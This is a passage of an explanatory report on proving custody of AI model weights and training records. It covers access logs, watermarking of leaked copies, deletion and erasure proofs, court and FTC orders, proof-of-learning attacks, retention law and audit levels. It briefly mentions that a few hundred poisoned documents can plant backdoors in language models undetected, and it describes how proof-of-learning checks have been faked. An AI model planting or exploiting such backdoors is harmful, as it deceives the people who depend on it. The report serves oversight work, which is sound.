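Logs can help account for copies made by people who had permission to use the weights. At Anthropic, an employee who wants access needs a physical security key, a reason and a second employee's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Each request can leave a record of who had access, why and for how long.

A log supports an exclusivity claim only if it is complete. For the worked example, it would have to include:

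- every occasion on which a person or program read the unencrypted weights
- every release of a key, and every backup of one
- every export to a drive or another site
- every period when the logging was switched off or someone bypassed it.

The key log would also have to start with the first useful checkpoint. If the developer encrypted the weights only after training, even a perfect log starting then would not show whether someone had copied an unencrypted checkpoint the week before.

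An outsider can look for unexplained key releases by comparing records from different systems. Suppose the key service released keys 96 times in May. The machines' records show 90 restarts and 4 backup tests, and staff requests account for one more release. That leaves one release unexplained. It may be a clerical error, but the developer should find out which machine received the key. The comparison is more convincing if the cloud company supplies the machines' records, because the developer would then need the cloud company's help to hide a release.

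Even a complete log can't show everything that people did with their access. An engineer with permission to run an experiment may save the weights somewhere else, and the log might contain only the approved request. Real logs also tend to have gaps. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the work it still had to do. A developer that claims that no other copy exists should disclose any such exceptions that affect the weights.

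### Tracing a leaked copy

A developer can also give each copy slightly different weights, which makes it possible to identify the source if one leaks. The differences have to be too small to affect the model's answers.

In a simplified version, the developer adds or subtracts 0.010 from each weight in a pattern that is different for each copy. The four-weight model from earlier started as 0.137, −0.842, 0.455 and 0.021. Copy 14 has the pattern + + − − and copy 39 has + − + −. A file then appears online with the weights 0.150, −0.849, 0.461 and 0.013, which match neither copy exactly because someone has trained it further. Subtracting the original weights leaves 0.013, −0.007, 0.006 and −0.008. The developer gives these the signs in each pattern and adds them up:

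- copy 14: 0.013 − 0.007 − 0.006 + 0.008 = 0.008
- copy 39: 0.013 + 0.007 + 0.006 + 0.008 = 0.034

Copy 39 is the better match. With only four weights, chance could easily give a misleading result, but a real mark can use a great many weights.

Brown and colleagues tested a more sophisticated mark on a small model. The mark contained 128 bits of information about when and where the copy was made, spread across randomly chosen weights in one layer. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read all of it after further training. They did not test whether someone could remove the mark on purpose. Two customers could compare their copies to see where the weights differed, which might help them remove it.

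Marking complicates the register. The 40 copies no longer have the same weights, so each needs its own hash and Merkle tree. A mark also identifies only the copy that leaked. If copy 39 leaked and a dozen people at the customer in Oslo could read it, the developer would know to question them first but not who was responsible.

An early leak shows how unlisted copies come to light. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it couldn't recover copies that people had already downloaded. When many approved recipients have identical files, the files can't show which recipient leaked them.

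In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The public first linked it to the French company Mistral because it answered much like Mistral Medium, a model the company offered as an online service. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older Mistral model. The leaked version was compressed, so a search for the original file's hash would have missed it. It also had a watermark, which may have helped Mistral trace the customer.

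Both leaks became known because someone published the files. A thief who used the weights privately would not have given Meta or Mistral that clue. A developer that has never found its weights online therefore has only weak evidence that nobody has stolen them.

### Three ways to delete a copy

Showing that one particular copy is gone is easier than showing that no others exist, because the checker knows which device to examine. The standards agency NIST finalised the current US guidance, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), in September 2025. The guidelines divide methods into "clear", which stops simple attempts to recover the data, "purge", which should also defeat the best laboratories, and "destroy", which does the same but leaves the device unusable.

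| Method | What happens | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting (usually "clear") | New data replaces the old wherever the user can write | The device has old data in places the user can't reach |
| Destroying the key ("purge") | The encrypted file remains, but nobody can read it | An unencrypted copy or a second key survives |
| Physical destruction ("destroy") | Someone burns, melts or shreds the device | The pieces are large enough for a laboratory to read |

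Overwriting is less reliable than it used to be because solid-state drives contain spare storage and move data around to even out wear. In the July 2025 draft of the guidance, Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of storage, but only 900 GB that the user can reach. The other 124 GB is more than enough to hold a model of 100 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Repeated overwriting, an old practice that the draft advises against, doesn't solve this. A drive may have a built-in erase command that reaches all its storage, but the user has to trust that the manufacturer designed it properly.

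Physical destruction can also leave data recoverable. Modern drives store data so densely that small fragments may still be readable, so the draft recommends shredding and pulverising only for the least sensitive data. Shooting a hole through a drive leaves much of it intact. Wiping a drive with a powerful magnet doesn't work on solid-state storage, and the final guidance no longer counts it as destruction even for magnetic disks, according to Connolly, in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*.

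A cloud customer can't shred a disk that it shares with other customers and may never be able to locate, so destroying the encryption key may be the only practical option. This typically takes a fraction of a second, whatever the size of the file, because erasing the 32-byte key makes even a 2 TB file unreadable.

### When destroying the key isn't enough

Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on key destruction to erase data if someone stored the data on the device before turning on encryption, or if nobody knows whether they did. Every copy of the key must also be destroyed, including backups and any copy a third party keeps for emergencies. If the key is itself encrypted with a second key, destroying the second key is enough, provided no readable copy of the first survives.

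Suppose the developer ends its contract for copy 14 in Frankfurt and destroys the key in its hardware security module. The cloud company never had the key, so the stored file is now useless to it. But copy 14 was serving customers, so machines in Frankfurt had decrypted the weights. The developer also needs to show that none of those machines saved a readable version to a local disk. Hardware attestation from them would help if the approved software couldn't save one.

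The method doesn't work for the original copy 39, because the customer in Oslo had the key and may have kept a backup of it or a readable copy of the weights.

Each copy should have its own key, or destroying the key to one will make the others unreadable too. Connolly notes that the final guidance also warns that future computers might break the encryption on data that will stay sensitive for many years. This is probably a smaller concern for weights than for medical records, since most models become outdated within a few years.

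### What a deletion certificate covers

The draft guidance recommends a certificate for each device, listing its manufacturer, model and serial number, the method and tool used, and the name and signature of the person who checked the result. It distinguishes verification (confirming that the erasure finished properly) from validation (deciding whether the erasure was good enough for the data involved). Normally nobody has to read the drive afterwards to look for surviving data.

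Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that if a company hasn't tracked its devices throughout their lives, its erasure certificates show only that it erased the devices they list. A developer could have valid certificates for 12 drives and have forgotten about a 13th.

### Proofs of secure erasure

A checker can also make a device prove that it has erased its memory. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed doing this by overwriting the memory. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes the simplest version, in which the checker sends enough random data to fill all the device's writable memory and the device sends it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that still has all of it has no room for anything else.

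Suppose a storage machine has 4 TB of memory and once held the 2 TB weights. The checker sends it 4 TB of random data, which takes about 53 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, and gets the same data back. The old weights must be gone, because the random data fills the whole memory. If the checker had sent only 3 TB, the machine could have kept 1 TB, which is enough for the 4-bit version of the weights. The checker therefore has to know the true size of the memory, including any spare storage that the drive normally hides.

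The device can also cheat with a relay, by keeping the weights and storing the random data on another machine. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) explain in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that most such methods therefore assume the device can communicate only with the checker. They developed three methods and proved them secure without full isolation. They particularly target cheap, simple devices, which have far less memory than an AI server.

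Some methods replace part of the data transfer with a calculation that needs the whole memory. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several. One erases all the memory and has a formal proof of security, but it needs so much computation that it may suit only devices with little memory. Another needs less computation but erases only a small fraction of the memory.

A proof of erasure covers only one device, so the developer could copy the weights to a second drive before passing the test on the first. An inspector could in theory fill all the developer's other storage at the same time to rule out copies there, but this would destroy everything else stored on it.

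### What regulators and courts have accepted

Authorities that order a company to delete a model have usually settled for much less than proof that no copy remains. In 2021 the FTC issued an order against Everalbum, a photo storage company that also traded as Paravision and had used facial recognition to organise customers' photos. The order required it to delete any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from users of its app, as well as some of the data itself. Washington Legal Foundation (2021) described this as apparently the first FTC settlement of its kind, although a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica had also covered algorithms.

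Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Lying in such a statement is punishable by up to five years in prison. But Everalbum itself decided which models the order covered, deleted them and reported that it had done so.

Two later cases were similar. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete data they had collected from children without their parents' permission, along with any models built from it. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete photos from its facial recognition system and any models built from them. It also had to tell other companies that had received the photos to do the same. This requirement addresses a gap in the certificates Facebook accepted from Cambridge Analytica.

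A company that breaks an FTC order can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, or punishment for contempt if the order came from a court. The FTC can normally demand records and interview employees to check whether a company has complied. It still relies heavily on the company's own account, because it would have to know where to look to find a copy that nobody had mentioned.

In *Bartz v Anthropic*, a group of authors sued Anthropic over books that it downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled that September, agreeing to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the downloaded files and any copies made from them, but it did not have to destroy any models.

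The agreement gives Anthropic 30 days after final judgment to destroy the files, unless it has a legal duty to keep them. The files may be evidence in other lawsuits, and destroying evidence can be an offence. Anthropic itself confirms the destruction, so the authors depend on its word, much as the FTC depended on Everalbum's. If they found that the files still existed, they could go back to the court.

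An authority that wanted stronger evidence could ask for the register entry for each copy, the serial numbers of the erased drives and the log of destroyed keys, and send someone to watch the erasure. That would help show that the copies the company had listed were gone. But a company ordered to delete every model trained on certain data must also identify those models, which it can do only if it has kept reliable training records.

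## Keeping training records that can be checked later

The usual fear about training records is that they are incomplete or that someone rewrote them after a complaint arrived, whereas with weights it is that someone has an extra copy.

Extra copies of the records can therefore be useful. A developer that gives a regulator its dataset list in January can't quietly change the list in June. (Datasets can also contain secrets and personal information, so theft still matters.)

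Training records are harder to gather than weights. Suppose the developer in the worked example trained its model on 60 TB of text, 30 times the size of the weights. The text is in one storage system and the code is in another, the cloud company has some of the logs, and a licensed news archive has never left its publisher. Engineers filter the text and remove duplicates every week, so the dataset has dozens of versions. Some of the text came from web pages that no longer exist, so nobody can download it again.

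### What to keep

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists six kinds of training record that a developer should sign and tie to the hash of the finished model. It is a position paper without measurements, but its list is a good starting point. The last column of the table adds a sensible time to publish a hash of each record.

| Record | Contents | When to commit |
|---|---|---|
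| Data | Names, versions and hashes of the datasets, and how the developer sampled from them | Before training, and again after any change |
| Code | Training scripts and their exact version | Before training |
| Software | Versions of the libraries and the system they run on | Before training |
| Settings | Optimizer, learning rate, batch size and random seeds | Before training |
| Computing | Type of chip and its driver software | Before training |
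| The run | Start and end times, logs, and hashes of the files it produced | During training |

Testing these records against the weights also requires checkpoints and the order in which the model saw the data. Checkpoints cost the most to keep. The weights from one checkpoint take up 2 TB, which costs roughly $50 a month to store, so the weights from 100 checkpoints would cost the developer about $5,000 a month. Full checkpoints, which include optimizer data, would cost about $35,000 a month. Keeping only a few would cost less, but a checker could then test only the stretches of training between the checkpoints the developer kept.

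### Committing before anyone asks

A developer can commit to a dataset by publishing the top hash of a Merkle tree of its documents. In Sharif's draft standard, the developer signs this hash and details such as the number of documents and their licences. The draft's sample record covers 15 million documents. Showing that one of them was in the dataset takes 24 hashes, or 768 bytes, and doesn't reveal the text of the others. The sample record also lists every document as licensed, but the signature doesn't prove that.

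An ordinary Merkle tree can't show that a document is absent, but one built from sorted hashes can, provided someone checks the sorting. The developer reveals the two neighbouring hashes between which the missing one would fall. This shows only that one exact version of the document wasn't on the list, because changing even a comma gives it a new hash.

The date on a training record has to come from someone other than the developer, because the developer can edit its own dates. A timestamping service receives the hash, adds the time and signs both without seeing the data.

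Suppose the developer trained its model from 1 November to 2 February, and a publisher complains in June. If the developer first commits to its dataset list in June, the commitment shows only that the list hasn't changed since then. The developer could have removed the publisher's articles from the list the day before. If it had committed on 31 October, the list could still be false, but the developer would have had to leave the articles out before it knew who would complain.

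A dishonest developer could also commit to ten different lists in October, then in June reveal whichever one suits it. A timestamping service wouldn't detect this, because it receives only hashes. To prevent this, an outside party can number the commitments and require the developer to say which training run each one belongs to before the run starts.

During training, the developer should commit to each checkpoint and each day's logs. Each commitment should include the previous hash, so that nobody can later change one day's entry without also changing the later ones. Sharif's draft links the later stages in a similar way. For example, the signed record for the weights contains the hash of the dataset record. The draft comes from one company and this version expired on 2 October 2026, so a developer that follows it can't claim to meet an agreed standard.

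Even a well-timed commitment doesn't show that the developer trained on the committed data. The developer could commit to an unobjectionable dataset and train on a different one.

### Proof-of-learning

Training consists of many small steps, and a checker can repeat some of them. For example, a model might have a single weight, which it multiplies by the input to get its answer. If the weight is 2 and the training data gives 3 as the right answer for an input of 1, the error is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1. A common rule changes the weight by −0.1 × 2 × error × input, or +0.2, so the next checkpoint should contain 2.2. If the records instead list 1 as the right answer, the rule gives 1.8, which doesn't match the checkpoint.

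*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to use training records to show who trained a model. The developer saves checkpoints, the training settings, the data used between checkpoints and hashes of that data. A checker confirms that the first weights look random, then reruns the steps that changed the weights most. The developer has to publish the data hashes with the rest of the record, or it could invent data afterwards to fit the checkpoints.

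The checker can't expect to get the same model by rerunning the whole training run, because small differences in how chips calculate build up. In tests on a small image model trained for 78,000 steps, repeating the whole run with the same data and starting weights gave a model about 96% as far from the original as an independently trained one. Repeating a single step gave a difference of 0.1% on the same scale. The checker therefore reruns short stretches and allows for a little error.

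Jia and colleagues argued that a thief who had only the finished weights would need at least as much computing to fake a training record as to train the model. Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented fake records that passed the check and took less computing than training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reported that this attack worked only with certain checking settings, but presented fakes that took much less computing and passed more generally. All seven of the original researchers worked on the 2022 paper. It also described a stricter check that stopped every known attack, but concluded that proving such a method secure would require a better understanding of training.

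Different data can lead to the same weights. In the one-weight model, for example, an input of 2 with a right answer of 4.5 also moves the weight to 2.2. So in a dispute over who trained a model, an outside timestamp from before the weights leaked is better evidence than a record that merely passes the test.

### Proof-of-training-data

A developer who fakes a training record to hide a dataset is harder to catch than a thief who fakes one to avoid the cost of training, because the developer has already paid for training and may be willing to spend much more on the deception. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces two methods for this harder case.

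One method makes the random choices in training depend on the data. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, combines the hashes with a short random number and hashes the result. This gives a seed that determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document changes the whole order, so a developer can't swap in a different dataset later and keep the same training history.

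The other method relies on memorisation. A model briefly becomes unusually good at predicting text it has just seen. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts a text, and the checker compares the loss on a training passage with the average loss on text kept out of training. With invented numbers:

| | Kept-out text | Passage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 6 | 3.20 | 3.21 | −0.01 |
| Checkpoint 7 | 3.18 | 3.02 | 0.16 |

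The jump suggests that training on the passage took place between checkpoints 6 and 7. If most passages recorded for that interval show the jump at a different point, or show no jump, the records are probably wrong.

Choi and colleagues ran their main tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. The new checks would need 1.3% as much computing as the training if they sampled 1% of the data. The checks detected invented checkpoints and records that joined two separate runs, and they could detect training that had skipped as little as 5% of the listed data in a segment.

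Hidden additions were harder to find, because a checker can't test for memorisation of a text they don't know about. Adding 50% more of the same sort of text to one segment, or 5% computer code, changed the weights by a suspicious amount, and rerunning the segment confirmed the problem. But a modest addition to a few segments could go undetected. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments. If one contained hidden data but looked normal, a checker able to rerun only three, picked at random, would have a one in six chance of including it.

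The checker also has to see the data, code and weights, and needs hardware that can repeat parts of the training. The seed method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because nobody knows in advance what data those attempts will produce.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

Newer methods are meant to let a checker verify training without seeing the data or the weights. Some exist as working software, and others are still designs.

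*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, which uses a computer's security chip to record hashes of the software, the training data and the resulting weights, and to produce a certificate that ties them together. The certificate could be good evidence about one round of fine-tuning if the chip is trustworthy and the recorded software reads only the listed data. It doesn't show how the original model was trained.

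*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof to tie a model to a dataset that an authority has signed. The paper's example is a doctor who wants to know that an answer came from a model trained on a hospital's approved records. To save time, the proof does not cover the individual training steps. Evidence that a model was trained on an approved dataset does not rule out that it was also trained on other data.

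In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove how well a committed model scores on texts the auditor chooses. The computation needed for a proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. For the parts of the calculation they tested, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The score measures what the model can do, but training on many different datasets could have led to the same score.

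Proving the training steps themselves is the most ambitious approach. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that researchers can fold proofs of single steps into one certificate for a whole run. Fine-tuning is the natural place to start because only a small adapter changes. For full training runs, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose the following:

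1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. During training, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. An auditor's device separately hashes the traffic between the machines, so the developer can't invent a run that never took place.
3. The auditor chooses a step and some random values from it. The developer reruns the step and proves that the committed data, weights and design produce those values.

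If an error affects 1% of the values, checking 4,605 of them at random would miss it about once in 10²⁰ attempts. The calculation is the same as for stored blocks, but with ten times the 460 samples used earlier.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. They contrast this with an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost by about 500,000. The difference comes mainly from checking sampled results instead of repeating the whole calculation inside the proof. Most of the remaining cost comes from making the chips give exactly the same result every time. The figures for that cost come from a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips, and the total for a 405-billion-parameter model is a projection.

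The developer would also have to store the weights from every recent step. For the worked example, 100 steps would take 200 TB.

| | Tested so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and Millet's AICert | Fine-tuning on Microsoft's cloud with public data | Training from scratch, and an outside audit |
| Namazi and colleagues' ZKPROV | A prototype that produces proofs in under a second | Proof of the training steps |
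| Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT | Main operations of models with up to 13 billion parameters | Evidence about the training data |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design | Some components | A complete system, about three years away by their estimate |

The three-year estimate depends on solving 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight. The paper says nobody has done this for a million or more parameters, but it also cites a system that proved one step of adapter fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds. Both claims can be true only if the first refers to the number formats that AI chips normally use, because the cited system proved a simplified version of the arithmetic.

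The design also doesn't cover training across several data centres, reinforcement learning, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token. The paper describes the last two as increasingly important to the strongest models. Commercial use may be even further off. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered zero-knowledge proofs even for a model's answers, which are much easier to prove than its training.

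### Data that nobody listed

A training record can match the weights and still omit some of the data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer that trains first on privately collected text and then on an approved dataset. The developer could keep perfect records of the second stage and leave out the first. Checking that the starting weights were random would expose this, but it would not reveal a small amount of data added in the middle of training.

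Sharif cites research in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise language models regardless of their size. In a dataset of 15 million documents, that is 0.0017%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, because these can involve very small amounts of data.

A developer could also train one model on forbidden books, have it write millions of pages, and train a second model on those pages. The second model's records could be complete and accurate without listing the books. A checker would also need the records of the model that wrote the pages, and of any model that supplied its training text.

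Evidence about unlisted data has to come partly from outside the training records. Invoices, download logs and storage bills can reveal a dataset that the training team left out. A copyright owner can also test whether the model reproduces its work, although a model may have learned from a text without being able to repeat it.

### "Possession, custody, or control"

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand documents and data from the other, a process called discovery. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers material in the other side's "possession, custody, or control". Control is enough, so a court doesn't have to decide whether a person can possess data, the question that decided the English database case.

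A party can control data that someone else stores. Some federal courts ask whether the party has a legal right to obtain the data, while others, including those in New York, ask whether it has the practical ability to get it. If the developer's contract lets it demand a copy of the publisher's news archive, a court would probably find that it controls the archive under either test. If the contract has ended but the publisher would still send a copy as a favour, a court might find control only under the practical ability test.

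A party must preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. If a party loses electronic data because it didn't take reasonable care, and nobody can restore or replace the data, Rule 37(e) lets the court order a remedy for the harm. The court can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the data was unfavourable, only if it finds that the party meant to deprive the other side of the data. A party can't get a log through discovery if nobody kept one, as Getty Images found with Stability AI's limited records in England.

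### The New York Times and OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used millions of its articles to train AI models. OpenAI let lawyers and experts for the Times and other newspapers search its training data on machines that OpenAI controlled, including two virtual machines set up for this purpose. In a parallel case that authors brought in California, the parties agreed to put the data on a computer without internet access in a secure room at OpenAI's office.

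On 14 November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the virtual machines, according to a letter that the newspapers' lawyers sent to the court six days later. Their team had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not the folder structure and file names. Without these, the lawyers said, they could no longer use the material to show where OpenAI had used the copied articles. They said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, but that their team had to redo about a week's work.

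OpenAI denied destroying evidence. It blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspapers had requested, and said the drive was meant only for temporary storage.

The accident destroyed part of the record of the search, not the training data. A manifest would have made it much less serious, because anyone could have hashed the recovered files and looked up their original names and folders in it. An inspector working on the other side's machine should send a new manifest of the results to a neutral party every day. The hashes wouldn't reveal the files' contents, but the file names might need to stay confidential.

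The newspapers' lawyers argued that OpenAI was better placed to search its own datasets. Later disputes concerned ChatGPT conversations. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to users. The duty to preserve new conversations ended in September. That November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

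Also in November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to disclose internal messages about why, in 2022, it had deleted two datasets of books taken from the pirate library LibGen. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling. A developer that deletes a dataset should write down the reason at the time, because an explanation written after a lawsuit begins has the same weakness as a late commitment.

### How long the law says to keep records

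The EU's AI Act sets different periods for different records:

| Record | Who keeps it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for a high-risk AI system (Article 18) | The provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| Logs that a high-risk system generates (Articles 19 and 26) | The provider and the organisation using the system, if they control the logs | At least six months, unless another law says otherwise |
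| Technical documentation for a general-purpose model (Article 54) | The EU representative of a provider based outside the EU | 10 years after the model goes on the market |

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Providers of general-purpose models must keep their documentation up to date, but the Act doesn't specify how long they must retain it. Providers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice commit to keeping earlier versions until 10 years after the model goes on the market. Sharif presents signed training records as evidence for Article 12 of the Act, but that article mainly concerns logs of a system in use.

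The original RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, required large developers to keep their full safety protocols and enough detail about their safety tests for outsiders to repeat them. They had to keep both for as long as a model was deployed, plus five years. Later amendments brought the Act much closer to California's SB 53, which requires a developer that removes information from its published safety documents to keep the full version for five years. The amended Act takes effect in January 2027, so developers can't rely on the 2025 text for their retention period.

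None of these rules requires a developer to keep the training data itself. The EU documentation for a general-purpose model has to describe the data's type, its origin and how the developer selected it. A developer could keep that description for 10 years, delete the 60 TB of text and still comply, but nobody could then rerun any of the training. Keeping the text for 10 years would cost about $180,000 at the storage price used earlier, a small fraction of the cost of training a large model.

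Sometimes the developer has to delete data because a person has a legal right to its removal or a settlement requires it, as in *Bartz v Anthropic*. Unless the records must be deleted too, the developer should keep each deleted file's hash, its entry in the dataset list and the date of deletion. Anyone with an identical file could then confirm that it was on the list.

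## Auditing custody independently

The developer usually compiles the register, keeps the logs and signs the deletion certificates itself. An independent auditor can check them all for a customer or regulator who has no access to the machines. But "audit" can mean anything from reading a company's security policy to searching its storage for files it didn't mention.

### What different audits let a reader conclude

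Suppose a customer wants to know whether the developer in the worked example really has only 40 copies. The common kinds of audit would tell it very different things:

| Kind of audit | What the auditor does | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Staff or a hired firm check the company's controls and report to its board | Usually nothing directly, because the report is private |
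| Agreed procedures | An outside accountant carries out tests the client has agreed to, and reports the results without an opinion | "We hashed 40 files, and all 40 matched the manifest." |
| Limited assurance | An outside auditor mainly asks questions and compares records | "Nothing we saw suggests that the register is incomplete." |
| Reasonable assurance | An outside auditor gathers enough evidence to give an opinion | "In our opinion, the register is complete in all material respects." |
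| SOC 2 Type I | An accounting firm examines the design of security controls on one date | The company had suitable rules |
| SOC 2 Type II | The firm also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often 3 to 12 months | The company generally followed its rules |
| ISO 27001 | A certification body checks how the company manages information security | The company has an organised way of dealing with security risks |

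Agreed-upon procedures suit readers with technical knowledge, because the accountant reports exactly what they did and leaves the reader to judge whether the tests were the right ones. For example, hashing 40 listed files can't reveal a 41st that was left off the list.

In the reasonable assurance opinion, a custody auditor should treat even one unlisted copy of the weights as material, because it is worth as much to a thief as any of the other 40. This is stricter than the standard for company accounts, where auditors ignore small errors because a missing $500 doesn't change anyone's view of a large company.

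SOC 2 audits use criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the audited company can add other subjects, such as confidentiality. The company also describes the system the auditor will examine, and it may leave out suppliers such as cloud companies. A developer could therefore get a clean report on the service its customers use while its checkpoints are on a research network outside that description. An ISO 27001 certificate also covers only the scope the company has defined. Before relying on either, a reader should check that the scope includes the places where the weights are stored.

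AI developers publicise SOC 2 and ISO certificates. However, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that outside assurance covers company-wide controls. They propose internal audit as one remedy. Internal auditors report directly to the board and should have unrestricted access to information, so they can look more deeply and more often than most outsiders. Their audits would include weight protection and access controls. These controls change more slowly than models, so the findings stay useful for longer. Ordinary IT auditors also have many of the skills needed to audit them.

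An internal audit team could check the developer's register every quarter, but a sceptical customer would still want an outsider's opinion. The company pays its internal auditors, and the board may be as keen as the managers to avoid bad news.

### Four assurance levels for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most advanced developers. The levels describe how much confidence an audit supports, not how safe the company is. They cover safety and security in general, including theft of weights. The last column below applies them to a custody statement.

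| Level | Time and estimated cost | Main evidence | Use for a custody statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of one AI system, plus the company's own statements | Very little |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; $1 million or more | Documents, logs, interviews and direct tests of selected areas | Testing listed copies and access rules |
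| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Access to every system and all relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Searching for copies that a careless company has missed or is concealing |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Testing a company that may be making a determined effort to deceive |

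Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

AAL-2 is the lowest level that could test a custody statement properly, because auditors at AAL-1 accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. Even at AAL-2, auditors assume that the areas they sampled are typical of the rest. That assumption is poor for unlisted copies, which are most likely to be where nobody normally looks.

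A custody audit covers only one subject, so the developer could borrow methods from the higher levels, such as unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, without paying for an AAL-4 audit of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues suggest these rewards for reports of theft or undisclosed computing. A researcher who knows about a forgotten copy could save the auditor weeks of searching.

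### A custody audit, step by step

For the worked example, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the scope.** Agree on the date, the companies covered and the files that count. The developer's custody statement left out checkpoints and compressed versions, so the auditor should either add them or state the omission prominently. The auditor should also build the list of 3,000 storage locations again from purchase records and cloud bills, because a location missing from the list will escape every later test.
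2. **Trace listed copies to storage.** Forty copies are few enough to test them all. The auditor records each device's serial number and requests 460 random blocks from each copy. For encrypted copies, the auditor also watches a key holder decrypt the file and compare its hash with the manifest.
3. **Search storage for unlisted copies.** This test goes in the opposite direction, from the storage to the register. An auditor who only follows entries in the register will never find a copy that isn't in it.
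4. **Reconcile the key, access and transfer logs.** The auditor gets each log from the organisation whose system recorded it and looks for key releases and transfers that the other logs don't explain. Missing entry numbers and periods without any entries need an explanation.
5. **Ask the cloud companies directly.** The register lists 18 copies in Germany, which should take up 36 TB. The auditor asks the cloud company how much data it stores for the developer, and where. If the answer is 38 TB, the auditor asks what the other 2 TB contains. "Please confirm these 18 copies" would probably not have revealed it.
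6. **Test deletion.** The auditor picks some deleted copies from the register, tries to restore them from old backups and asks the key service to use their destroyed keys. Both attempts should fail. The auditor also compares the drives the developer has bought with those it still has and those it has destroyed.
7. **Visit without notice.** The auditor picks a site and a day at random, counts the drives and looks for machines that aren't on the list. Contracts with the cloud company and the customer in Oslo have to allow this in advance.

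California will gain some experience of the sixth step from 2028, when it begins requiring data brokers (companies that trade in personal information) to undergo an audit every three years of how they handle deletion requests. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, urged the state's privacy agency to make auditors verify the brokers' conclusions independently, and warned against auditors who simply accept what a broker tells them.

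### Why the search has to cover everything

Auditors usually test a sample, but a sample is unlikely to find a few unlisted copies. Suppose there are 3 among the 3,000 locations and the auditor searches 300 locations at random. The chance of missing all three is:

(2,700 ÷ 3,000) × (2,699 ÷ 2,999) × (2,698 ÷ 2,998) = 0.729

The auditor therefore has only about a 27% chance of finding at least one, even if the search recognises every copy it encounters. Larger samples improve the odds slowly:

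| Locations searched | Chance of finding at least one of 3 copies | Chance of finding a single copy |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 27% | 10% |
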